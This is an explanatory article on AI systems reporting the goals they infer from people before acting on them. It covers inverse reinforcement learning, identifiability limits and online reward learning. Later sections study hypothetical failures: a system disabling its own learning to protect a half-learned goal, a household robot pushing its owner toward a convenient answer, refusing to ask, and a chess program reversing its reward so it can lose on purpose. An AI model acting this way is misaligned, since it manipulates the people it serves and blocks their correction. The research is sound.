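# Getting a learning system to report the goals it infers instead of acting on them

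## Reporting a goal instead of pursuing it

Goal inference is the part of machine learning concerned with working out what a person wants from what they do, choose or say. Engineers use it because most people act on their goals but cannot write them down in a form that a machine can use. Usually, the system infers a goal and then pursues it. A smaller body of work considers systems that first present the inferred goal to people, and nothing acts on that goal until they have replied. This presentation, called a goal report, can be sentences, a table of numbers, a few samples of behaviour or a list of competing candidate goals.

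### The three-step plan, and a stop in the middle of it

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes the usual design in three steps. The system observes its user's words and actions, infers the user's preferences, and then tries to improve the world according to those preferences, perhaps working alongside the user and asking for clarification. Christiano thinks well of this plan, largely because engineers can build such systems today, in areas where people already want help, and the difficulties will appear in a concrete form that people can study. His reservations concern the second step, because a system needs some account of how people make mistakes before it can infer what they were trying to do.

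A goal report comes between inferring a goal and acting on it. The system observes and infers as before, then states the inferred goal, and the user confirms, corrects or rejects it. The same machine, another machine or the user may then act on the goal, but only once the user has confirmed or corrected it.

Clarifying questions already do part of this job. The standard mathematical treatment of the three-step plan is the assistance game, a two-player model in which a human knows what they want and a robot has to work it out from the human's actions. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an agent that shops for cake ingredients. The agent can search the stock, fill the cart, check out or ask a question, and the best strategy balances the drawbacks of asking against the quality of the final cart.

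GOOD records the goals it infers as ordinary sentences. For example, it revises "buy cake ingredients" to "vanilla cake for 12" and later adds "no dairy". A language model compares rival sets of goals two at a time and picks the likelier one. The program passes the sets that win a high enough share of comparisons to the module that chooses actions. It also passes along the weaker candidates, marked as uncertain, so that the module can bring them up in conversation. Anyone could read the inferred goals, but the system can start shopping before anyone has read them.

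In an assistance game, the agent can choose between asking the human a question and taking other actions, and it asks when its own estimates favour asking. An agent that is confidently wrong about dairy therefore has no reason to ask about it. If the agent is required to report its goal, the user sees that goal whether or not the agent has any doubts.

Researchers have also removed other steps from the three-step plan. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) drops the inference step and trains an assistant to increase the person's influence over what happens, whatever the person wants. Some researchers go further and propose AI systems with no goals at all.

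### A robot with a cup of coffee

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who teaches a robot to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person demonstrates the task several times, taking care to keep the cup upright and not hit anything. On some runs the cup passes close to a laptop, and on others it stays well clear. When the robot later does the job alone, it keeps the cup level but passes uncomfortably near the laptop.

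Suppose the short path across the table goes past the laptop. The arm movements the robot saw in the demonstrations then fit at least two explanations. The user may want coffee quickly and not be worried about the laptop, or may very much want coffee kept away from the laptop but have been too busy keeping the cup level to steer around it.

A few terms make the example precise. A *policy* is the rule by which the robot, or the person, chooses an action in each situation. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how good it is, and it serves as the usual formal stand-in for a goal. Merker and colleagues build theirs from features, meaning measurable aspects of the task, each with a weight. For the coffee robot with speed added, it might look like this:

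reward = w_level × (how upright the cup is) + w_laptop × (distance from the laptop) + w_speed × (speed)

The reward for a whole trip is the sum of the rewards at each moment. The weight w_laptop is large if the user cares a lot about the laptop and zero if the user does not care at all. In this model, the weights are all the robot has to learn about its user.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that scores well on it. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) define *inverse reinforcement learning* as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted the reward function rather than a copy of the behaviour because they considered it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in *Learning from humans*, The Gradient's introduction to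 the field. If someone moves the table, a copied arm movement becomes useless, but the reward function's weights still apply. A reward function is also a natural thing to report because it is compact, and a user can check three weights far more quickly than a thousand arm positions.

People do not behave optimally, of course, and most later work replaces that assumption with the *noisy-choice model*. On this model people choose better options more often, with

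probability of choosing a route ∝ exp(β × reward of that route)

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Take two routes whose rewards differ by one point. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, so each route has a 50% chance. At β = 1 the better route wins about 73% of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99%. To learn from demonstrations, the robot uses the formula in reverse and looks for the weights under which the routes it saw would have been likely.

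For many tasks, nobody can list the features that make behaviour good. A good email reply, for example, can't be defined by features like uprightness and distance. In these cases engineers train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how a person would rate a piece of behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard arrangement, in which a user's feedback trains the reward model and the reward model's scores train an agent. The paper presents this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it, and it does, but both kinds of training run at the same time, so the agent is already optimising the learned goal while the user is still correcting it. Reporting the goal requires a pause here, so that the user can correct the goal before the agent starts optimising it.

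### The person's goal, the inferred goal and the system's own goal

The word "goal" has several meanings in this literature, and the coffee robot helps to distinguish them. The user's goal is to get coffee soon without any of it landing on the laptop. The goal the robot has inferred for the user might be a set of weights with w_laptop close to zero. The goal the robot itself pursues is whatever steers its arm.

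In a simple robot, the inferred goal and the pursued goal coincide because the engineers feed the inferred weights to the program that plans the arm's movements. Soares (2015) makes the general point with an analogy from evolution in *The Value Learning Problem*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but people who learn this do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. Understanding the process that made them does not change their preferences. By the same reasoning, a machine intelligent enough to understand what its designers meant has no automatic tendency to do it, so the designers have to build that tendency in.

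Soares offers this as a warning, but it also makes it possible to build a system that only reports goals. If knowing a person's goal does not bring with it any drive to pursue that goal, engineers can try to build in the knowledge without the drive. Soares characterises inverse reinforcement learning as an attempt to "identify and maximize" another agent's reward function, but in the founding paper Ng and Russell define it only as identifying that function. They propose using it to acquire skilled behaviour by apprenticeship and to ascertain what reward function a natural system optimises. The second use does not require pursuing the goal, as when a biologist studies what a foraging bee optimises.

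Because of the same gap, however, a report of the inferred goal describes the system's view of the user but doesn't show what drives the system. A robot could have a perfect model of the user's wishes, print it on request and pursue a different goal. It could also, in principle, print something other than what it has inferred. A report is *faithful* if it matches the inference, even if the inference is wrong about the user. If the robot has wrongly concluded that the user doesn't care about the laptop, "the laptop does not matter to you" is still a faithful report.

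### What a report might buy

The most obvious benefit of a report is that the user can correct a mistake before the robot acts on it. Under the three-step plan, the user discovers the error when the robot moves the cup past the laptop, or when the cup tips over. With a report, the user reads that the robot thinks speed matters and the laptop does not, and objects before anything has moved.

This depends on the user noticing the error. Leike and colleagues make a similar assumption, that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, and they acknowledge that it doesn't always hold. Goal reports need a slightly different assumption, because the user judges a description of a goal rather than an outcome. This assumption seems safest for mistakes that the report states explicitly, and is much less safe for omissions. Merker and colleagues assume that the robot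 starts with a list of candidate features. If nobody put the laptop on the list, the report won't mention it, and the user has to notice that it is missing. Soares worries about considerations so obvious to people that nobody thinks to include them in the training data. The same people will be reading the report, so they may not notice when it omits those considerations.

Soares therefore suggests that a safe learner find the dimensions its data barely cover and ask the operators about them. He warns that the system could spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and not ask whether the happy-looking figures it is supposed to value need brains until long after the programmers have lost interest. Human attention is scarce in any such scheme, and a report that listed every doubt with equal emphasis would use it up.

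A less obvious benefit of having a system report a goal is that this can avoid giving it a motive to stop its own learning. Soares describes a hypothetical system that rates possible outcomes, takes whichever action leads to the best-rated one, and revises its ratings as people supply labelled examples. Midway through training, it gives high ratings to a world full of cheap animatronic figures that mimic happy people. It can predict that further examples would lower those ratings and lead it to build fewer figures, which is a worse outcome by its current ratings. If it can remove the machinery through which it learns, doing so may lead to the best-rated outcome. Engineers could try to lock the relevant code, but Soares doubts that anyone could trust the lock once the system can model and modify itself.

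The argument only works if the system uses its ratings to choose its actions. If it doesn't, it has no reason to protect a half-learned goal, because how highly it rates the animatronic figures doesn't affect what it does. In the coffee case, a robot that wrongly assigns no weight to the laptop would then gain nothing by avoiding the user's correction.

Reporting goals and asking questions are still actions. Soares points out that any query affects the operator in some way, so the process that selects the reports and questions also needs monitoring. Keeping goal inference separate from action also protects the user only while the two remain separate. Once the user approves a goal and gives it to a machine that acts on it, that machine has the usual reasons to resist if the user later wants to change the goal.

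People can also inspect a reported goal. Leike and colleagues argue that if people understand the learned reward function, they know what the agent is optimising for. They can also tell two kinds of failure apart. A robot that soaks the laptop because its reward weights ignore laptops needs better information about its user, while one that soaks it despite sensible weights needs better control of its arm. Nobody could tell which from the spill alone. Both benefits depend on people understanding the reward function, which is easy when it has three weights and very hard when it is a large neural network.

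### One task, or everything a person values

Reporting the goal of a single task is a modest aim, and some systems already do a version of it. *OrchVis* (2025) presents a system that coordinates several AI agents. When a user describes a trip to San Francisco in ordinary language, the system turns the request into a tree of goals, with flight, hotel and itinerary at the top and finer goals collapsed beneath them. The user can rewrite any goal or constraint before execution begins. The system has little to infer, because the user has just stated what they want. But it reports the goals before acting on them, as proposed, and collapsing the finer ones is a sensible way to handle users' limited attention.

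*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempo, a more ambitious system from Stanford that tries to infer a person's long-term life goals from screenshots of their computer use. Tempo groups clicks and keystrokes into actions, actions into activities, and activities into what the psychologist Robert Emmons called strivings, the pursuits a person keeps returning to. It then shows the person the whole hierarchy to edit and treats their edits as constraints on later inferences.

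Sapkota and colleagues' leading example resembles the coffee robot's problem. Someone who prices apartments in another city and looks up school districts may be building a stable home for a growing family, or leaving a community where they no longer belong. The researchers hold that more data or better models will not always settle such cases, and they give the person the final say.

In a week-long trial, 14 participants rated the accuracy of the inferred strivings at 1.25 on average, on a scale from −3 to +3, with 80% at 1 or above. That is encouraging for such a vague target, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each participant had first answered twelve questions about their own life, so the system had more than screenshots to work from. The ratings also reflect whether people recognised themselves in the result, which they could do even if it were a flattering guess. Sapkota and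 colleagues cite evidence that AI descriptions of people's values can change how people see themselves.

In the ambitious version, a system would infer and report everything people value, well enough to guide decisions on any subject. Christiano draws the boundary between this and narrower versions by domain, arguing that inferring goals under a simple model of human error can work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Soares draws it by whether the operators know what they mean. "Cure cancer and then await instruction" is a concrete goal, but the operators couldn't spell out what "Do what I would want, if I had more knowledge and time to think" requires.

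This matters more for reports than for most other designs, because a report relies on the reader to spot its mistakes. The owner of the laptop can easily see that a weight of zero is wrong, but nobody can so easily check a claim about what they would value after years of reflection. *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* discusses a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that the AI need not solve this by itself, so long as it is "well-motivated" and asks people what they prefer, presenting the options and their consequences informatively. This depends heavily on how the AI presents them, because, as Soares points out, a very capable system searching for persuasive moral arguments may find some that are convincing but invalid. If it then asks a person whether such an argument is valid, their "yes" is useless as a label. The coffee robot's user can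 correct it by replying, but when a system infers what people would value after reflection, its report may have produced the reply.

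## What the evidence about a person's goals leaves open

Suppose the coffee robot's user repeated the task every day for a year and the robot recorded every movement. Even if it learned to predict the user's routes perfectly, it could not work out from the routes alone what the user wants. People pursue their goals imperfectly, so the same behaviour fits one goal pursued well and a different goal pursued badly. To choose between them, the robot has to assume something about how its user makes mistakes. If the goal report leaves that assumption out, the user cannot correct it.

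### Three people who take the same route

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) formalize the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns R into a policy. The planner therefore contains all the person's skill, haste, forgetfulness and bias. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π whenever p(R) = π. At best, an observer knows π and has to infer both p and R from it.

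Take a single choice. The user could carry the cup along a short route past the laptop or a long route well away from it, and takes the long one. At least three pairs explain this:

| User | Reward for long route | Reward for short route | How the user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the route with the highest reward |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the route with the lowest reward |
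| No goal | 0 | 0 | Takes the long route whatever the rewards |

The rational user wants the coffee kept away from the laptop. The perverse user wants it close to the laptop but always does the opposite of what they want. The user with no goal doesn't care where the coffee goes and simply walks that way. Another demonstration would not help tell them apart, because the same three explanations would fit whatever the user did next.

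Mindermann and Armstrong's first theorem extends this to all behaviour. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore limits which pairs of planner and reward function are possible, but it rules out no reward function. A machine that acts on its inference could therefore do badly. Using an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, Mindermann and Armstrong point out that whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall, and the observed behaviour doesn't exclude that reward function.

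The noisy-choice model has the same gap, because its probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the reward. If the user takes the long route 73% of the time, that route may be worth one point more to them, with β = 1, or two points more, with β = 0.5. It may also be worth one point less, with β = −1, which describes someone who tends to pick the worse option. The model's usual form excludes this last case by requiring β to be zero or higher, which is sensible but doesn't come from the data.

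### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that the common practice of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts fails here, even though the perverse user looks contrived. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

Any planner and reward function that together explain the user's behaviour can also generate it, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Several useless explanations come very close to that minimum. One gives the user no goal, and needs only the program for the behaviour and an instruction to ignore rewards. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the user actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and pairs this with a planner that picks the action with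 the highest immediate reward. A third reverses both signs, so that the user's actual actions get a reward of -1 and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. A system that reported one of these explanations would tell the user that they want nothing, that they want to do exactly what they do, or that they want to avoid everything they do.

A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour combines a plausible reward function with a planner that acts on it. Adding a minus sign to each leaves the behaviour the same and barely lengthens the program that describes them. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a plausible goal from its exact opposite.

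Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the useless ones, because separating what people want from how they err requires a lot of detail about the errors. In an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those buyers would need the size of the effect for each product, as well as judgements that the behaviour does not settle, such as what counts as rational. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about the rational answer to a puzzle after hearing an argument.

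This part of the case is plausible but not rigorous. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program. Mindermann and Armstrong accept this and restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. The argument about opposite goals needs only the much weaker assumption that a minus sign adds little to a program's length, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone cannot reliably identify the goal.

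### The easy version of the problem

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without the theorem. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes the usual limits on data and computing power, but he considers it far from solved.

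Christiano calls the model of the user's mistakes "the main affair" because of what people would use the inferred goal for. If they only wanted a machine to carry coffee as well as the user does, it could copy the user, including the near misses. To do better than the user, it has to decide which parts of the user's behaviour are mistakes and leave them out. The model of mistakes therefore determines what the machine will do differently from the user.

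Engineers also can't learn this model in the usual way, by judging it on how well it predicts. "The user doesn't mind the laptop" and "the user minds but gets distracted" can predict exactly the same routes, so predictive accuracy can't be used to choose between them. Christiano isn't confident that cognitive science will settle the matter. A principled answer to what the human brain is optimising might well be reproductive success, which is not what anyone is looking for, or the question may turn out not to be well defined.

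The table in Christiano's problem includes everything the person would say if asked, because answers are also behaviour. Conversation therefore does not resolve the difficulty. A user who always acted against their own goals would reject a correct goal report and approve a wrong one. Treating a "yes" as agreement assumes that people know what they want and say so.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example that shows how much depends on the model of mistakes. A person can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). They can also go home instead of buying, or after buying, for a reward of 0. The person discounts the future hyperbolically, a pattern that fits human choices fairly well, so a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full value.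 The plan looks different before and after the purchase:

before buying: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

after buying: −16 + 30/2 = −1

People with the same reward function can act differently when their preferences change over time. Before buying a gym membership, three people all prefer buying it and exercising to going home, but after buying it they would all rather go home than exercise. The one who sticks to the original plan buys the membership and exercises. The one who decides afresh at each step buys it and goes home. The one who foresees the change in preference never buys it.

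An observer who sees a person pay for a gym and then leave might wrongly conclude that the person doesn't value fitness. Assuming the right kind of discounting does not fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of people who discount in this way generally does not contain enough information to identify the best policy for them.

False beliefs also make it hard to infer a person's goals from their choices. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a shopper called Ben who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains it. Evidence that Ben hates anchovies would suggest a mistake, but that evidence has to come from something other than this choice.

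### When modest assumptions are enough

Goal inference may still be possible. People constantly judge what others want and where they have slipped up, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a few of these will be enough, and that data can supply the rest.

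This is a reasonable hope for narrow tasks, where Christiano too accepts a simple model of human error. If the robot assumes that its user is trying to do the job and mostly succeeding, it can rule out the absurd explanations, that the user is perverse or has no goal. But it can't rule out two that matter, that the user is indifferent to the laptop or was distracted by the cup, because both describe a competent person making an effort.

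*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) analyses mathematically how far a person may depart from each standard model of how goals produce behaviour before the inferred goal is wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the true relationship between human preferences and behaviour as very complex. A simple model will therefore be wrong somewhere, but its errors matter only if they affect the task at hand.

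A goal report lets the user correct both the goal the system inferred and its model of the user's mistakes. The coffee robot can report that it took the user's routes to mean indifference to the laptop, and the user can reply that they were concentrating on the cup. To use that reply, the robot has to assume that the user understood the report and answered honestly. This assumes much less than a complete theory of human error would, and it is safe enough in the case of a laptop on a table.

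### Different numbers, same behaviour

Suppose now that the user plans perfectly and the robot knows it. Several reward functions would still fit. Doubling every reward, for instance, changes nothing about which route is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a less obvious family of changes that also leaves the best policy alone:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

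Here s is the situation before a step and s′ is the situation after it. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and the potential Φ assigns a number to each situation. These numbers can be anything, except that Φ must be 0 wherever the task ends. Each step's reward increases by the potential of s′, multiplied by γ, and decreases by the potential of s.

Consider a corridor with a start, a middle and an end, and let γ = 1 so that later rewards count in full. Under R, the step from the start to the middle earns 0 and the step from the middle to the end earns 10. Now set Φ(middle) = 6 and make Φ zero elsewhere:

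start to middle: 0 + 6 − 0 = 6

middle to end: 10 + 0 − 6 = 4

The whole journey is worth 10 under either reward function. Someone who walks to the middle and turns back gains 6 and then loses 6, for a total of 0, the same as under R. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the added rewards around any closed loop must sum to zero, because otherwise the loop becomes worth walking for its own sake. If a walker got a bonus of 6 for every arrival at the middle and lost nothing by turning back, they could go back and forth forever without reaching the end. Ng and colleagues prove that, apart from rescaling, adding differences in potential is the only change that is safe without further assumptions about the environment.

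R and R′ both lead a machine to walk to the end of the corridor, but the difference between them matters to a person reading a goal report. R appears to mean that only reaching the end counts, while R′ appears to mean that getting halfway is the larger part of the job. A user might reject R′ as a mistake even though it would produce exactly the behaviour they want. One way to avoid this is to report the value of whole journeys, which is the same under both.

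Other ambiguities are harmless until conditions change. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly what various kinds of evidence leave open when the data are unlimited and the assumed model of the person is correct. For a person who follows the noisy-choice model, the policy leaves open both the choice of potential and how reward is divided among an action's possible results, so long as the average stays the same.

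The coffee task shows why this second gap matters. Suppose one in ten trips past the laptop ends in a spill. A user who dislikes spills might assign −10 to a spill and 0 to a safe trip, for an average of −1. Another user might assign −1 to every trip past the laptop, whether or not the coffee spills, because they dislike having the cup there. Their average is also −1, so both users avoid the short route equally often. If someone then puts a lid on the cup and spills stop, the short route's average rises to 0 for the first user but stays at −1 for the second. The robot could not have learned which user it had from demonstrations with the open cup.

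Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a new environment behaves differently in enough situations, a learned reward function that fitted the old environment perfectly can be almost anything in the new one. They also find that most of the data sources they study are enough to find the best policy in the environment the data came from. A system therefore has more reason to report what the evidence left open when it uses the inferred goal in a new environment.

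Some kinds of evidence leave fewer possibilities open. In the corridor, an engineer could ask a person to compare a single step to the middle with standing still. If the person's reward function is R, both options are worth 0 and each answer is equally likely. If it is R′, the step is worth 6 more, and with β = 1 the person picks it more than 99% of the time. Under the noisy-choice model, enough comparisons between pieces of behaviour like these would determine the reward of every possible step, though choosing which comparisons to ask for is a separate problem. The noise helps, because how often people pick the worse option indicates how much worse they think it is. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the noise having this precise form.

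### A person who is still finding out

People often learn what they like by trying things, so a user may not yet have the settled way of acting assumed so far. Someone new to a film service might watch a documentary, a comedy and several thrillers before discovering that they prefer thrillers. A system that treats every early choice as an expression of taste will count the documentary and the comedy as preferences, when the person was only trying them out.

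Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study what an observer can infer about two kinds of learner in this setting. One is a *no-regret* learner, which may choose badly at first, but whose average loss from not picking the best option shrinks towards zero. For this kind of learner, they prove that no method can be guaranteed to recover more than the best option in each situation.

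The proof uses a viewer who watches a thriller every night from the first night on. This viewer may love thrillers and care nothing for other films, or may like every genre equally, in which case thrillers suit them as well as anything else. Both kinds of viewer behave identically forever, so any guess the observer makes stays badly wrong for at least one of them.

Finding the best option, by contrast, is almost trivial. The observer can give a reward of 1 to whatever the person chose last time and 0 to everything else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that, when each choice stands alone, following this rule loses at most one point more in total than the learner does. That may be good enough for choosing tonight's film, but as a report of the person's goals it contains almost no information, much like the useless explanation that people want to do exactly what they do. If thrillers disappeared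 from the service, the report would not show what the viewer wanted instead.

The other kind of learner follows the noisy-choice model throughout. Their estimates of what they like become accurate, but they still sometimes choose worse options, and how often they choose each option is evidence of how much they like it. Suppose a viewer settles at 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% documentaries. With β = 1, thrillers are worth log(60/30), or about 0.7 points, more than comedies, and comedies are worth log(30/10), or about 1.1 points, more than documentaries. With β = 2, both gaps are half as large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, once the viewer has tried every genre, the total error of this method has a limit that depends on how fast the viewer learns. If the viewer learns quickly enough, the average error per choice falls towards zero.

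The better result depends on the strong assumption that the observer knows β and the viewer's estimates eventually become accurate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect noisy chooser would need to estimate rewards perfectly, which people with limited time and attention do not do. Improving estimates also make a detailed goal report harder to produce, because as people get better at choosing, they reveal less about how they rank the options they no longer pick.

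### What a complete report includes

A complete report from the coffee robot would begin with its inference that the user wants the cup kept level and the coffee delivered quickly, and does not mind the cup passing near the laptop.

It would then state the robot's assumptions about how its user acts and errs. The robot assumed that the user was trying to do the job well, knew where the laptop was, had finished learning the task, and would have steered around the laptop if they cared about it. Any of these assumptions could be false, and the user may find it easier to spot a wrong assumption about their own behaviour than a wrong weight, because they would know, for example, whether they were rushing that morning.

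Finally, the report would include the rival goals that fit the demonstrations equally well. In the main one, the user does mind about the laptop but was concentrating on the cup. The report should also include the practical difference, which is that the robot would take the longer route if this rival were correct.

The robot can't list every rival explanation of the user's behavior, because there are infinitely many. Explanations whose rewards differ only by a potential lead to the same route, so the robot can list one and omit the rest. It can rule out the possibility that the user is trying to fail by stating its assumption that the user is trying to succeed. The explanations most worth the user's attention are those that would make the robot act differently where it will work, including places with no demonstrations.

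De Font-Reaulx points out that he would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. He argues that a system can infer values like this from others it already knows, such as a concern for health, because people value many things for the sake of something else. If he is right, a report can include values the person has never shown. It should then mark which values the system inferred from observed choices and which it inferred from the person's other values, because the person has had no chance to contradict the second kind through their actions.

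## Stopping the learner from steering what it learns

The coffee robot learned from demonstrations that were already over, so its actions could not change the evidence. But many systems keep learning from people while they work, and their behaviour affects those people. If such a system would receive more reward under one goal than another, it has an incentive to get people to express that goal.

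### Cook or wash

Suppose a household robot has to work out whether its owner wants it to cook dinner or wash clothes this evening, and considers the two equally likely. If the owner wants dinner, cooking is worth 10 points and washing nothing. If the owner wants clean clothes, washing is worth 4 and cooking nothing. The robot adopts whichever goal the owner states and then earns points under that goal. It has three options:

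cook without asking: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

ask, then do what the owner says: ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7

push the owner towards cooking, then cook: 10 − 2 = 8

The last line is based on the assumption that pushing always works, with 2 points deducted for the time and effort it takes. The robot pushes, and it would do so for any deduction below 3. This is a poor result judged by what the owner wanted beforehand. Half the time the owner wanted clean clothes, so the dinner is worth 5 points on average, or 3 after the deduction.

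A system can push people toward an answer in ways that look innocent. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists several ways to get a convenient answer, such as asking when people are tired, using leading questions or choosing whom to ask. The household robot might just mention the fresh fish in the fridge before it asks.

In Soares's example of the animatronic figures, a system protects a goal it has half learned. The household robot starts out giving its two goals equal weight, but it still interferes because it is rewarded according to whichever goal it ends up with.

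### Learning a goal or choosing one

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) states the problem in general form. A *history* is the complete record of what a system did and observed. A *learning process* is any rule that takes a history and returns a probability for each candidate reward function. The household robot's rule returns "cook" with certainty after any history in which the owner says "cook", whether or not the robot pushed the owner to say it. The definition is deliberately broad, so it also covers a robot that writes "cook" on a slip of paper and then reads its own note as an instruction.

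A process is *unriggable* if the system cannot change its own average conclusion. For each policy, take every history that could follow, weight it by its probability, and average the reward functions that the rule returns. The result has to be the same for every policy, from every point in the history onwards. The household robot fails this test:

average conclusion if it asks: ½ R_cook + ½ R_wash

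average conclusion if it pushes: R_cook

A process is *uninfluenceable* if it only uncovers facts that the system's actions cannot change. Armstrong and colleagues use *environment* to mean a full description of how the world would respond to anything the system did, including what each person would answer. In an uninfluenceable process, the environment determines the probability of each reward function, and the history matters only as evidence about which environment the system is in:

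P(R | history) = sum over environments of P(R | environment) × P(environment | history)

Suppose the household robot's goal were to do whatever the owner wanted at breakfast, before the robot was switched on. If the robot then pushed the owner into saying "cook", that answer would give it no information about what the owner had wanted at breakfast. Cooking in response would be worth 5 − 2 = 3 and asking would be worth 7, so the robot would ask.

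Armstrong and colleagues illustrate both properties with a child who chooses between banking and medicine by asking one parent. If the child knows that the parents agree but doesn't know which career they favor, the process is uninfluenceable, because both parents would give the same answer. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child picks a career by picking a parent. If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but still influenceable. Each career is equally likely whichever parent the child asks, but when the parents disagree, the outcome depends on which one the child asked.

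The child follows the same rule in all three cases, and only the child's beliefs about the parents differ. Engineers therefore cannot judge from the rule alone whether a learning process is safe. They also need to know what the system expects people to say.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same best policy. The set of all deterministic environments, in which a given series of actions always produces the same observations, is always large enough.

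The theorem concerns behaviour, so it is less reassuring for anyone reading a goal report. To build the equivalent process for the child with two independent parents, Armstrong and colleagues need a goal worth 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's whenever both parents would say "banker". This goal makes the averages correct, but neither parent expressed it.

Unriggable processes can also go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails, with a reward for winning. Before the toss, the program can reverse the reward, so that it earns a point when its opponent wins. The chance that it ends up with a reward for a white victory is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. The program still reverses the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

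### Refusing to ask, and asking for show

Armstrong and colleagues identify four failures, including pushing people towards a profitable goal and refusing to learn. The household robot might refuse to learn if it already knew that its owner would say "wash", because asking would then be worth 4. If it doesn't ask, its rule leaves it evenly split between the two goals and cooking is worth 5, so it cooks without asking.

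Armstrong and colleagues found the same behaviour in a small simulation of the career example. A program on a grid could collect money, worth 10 under the banker's reward function, or a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor's. It could visit either parent first, and each move cost 0.1. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the program learned to visit neither and go straight for the money. This earned 4.9 by the program's own calculation, but −0.1 under the doctor's reward function, which either parent would have confirmed.

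A system can also "learn" something it already knows. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the program still walked over to hear her say it before collecting the money. Its rule treated her answer as certain only after the program had heard it, even if the program could predict it. The detour reduced its reward from 9.9 to 9.5.

The fourth failure is choosing an action that is worse under every candidate goal. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and the child knows this. Banking is worth 10 and medicine 1. Asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1, whichever career is right:

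| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Worth under the banker's reward function | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 |
| Worth under the doctor's reward function | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
| Reward function the child ends up with | Banker | Doctor |
| Worth under that reward function | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by one point whichever career is right. The child asks the mother anyway, because it chooses by comparing the 9 and the 1 in the bottom row. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to a guaranteed loss of this kind. They also prove that any riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of its reward functions, so a riggable process that seems to behave well may do so because of the particular numbers involved.

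### The conditions from 2015

Armstrong had described the refusal to ask five years earlier, in a thought experiment called "Cake or Death". An agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is right and that killing people is right, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can ask which view is correct, and it has worked out that the answer will be "cake". It chooses not to ask, because asking would lead it to bake one cake, worth 1, whereas if it stays undecided it values three deaths at half of 3, or 1.5.

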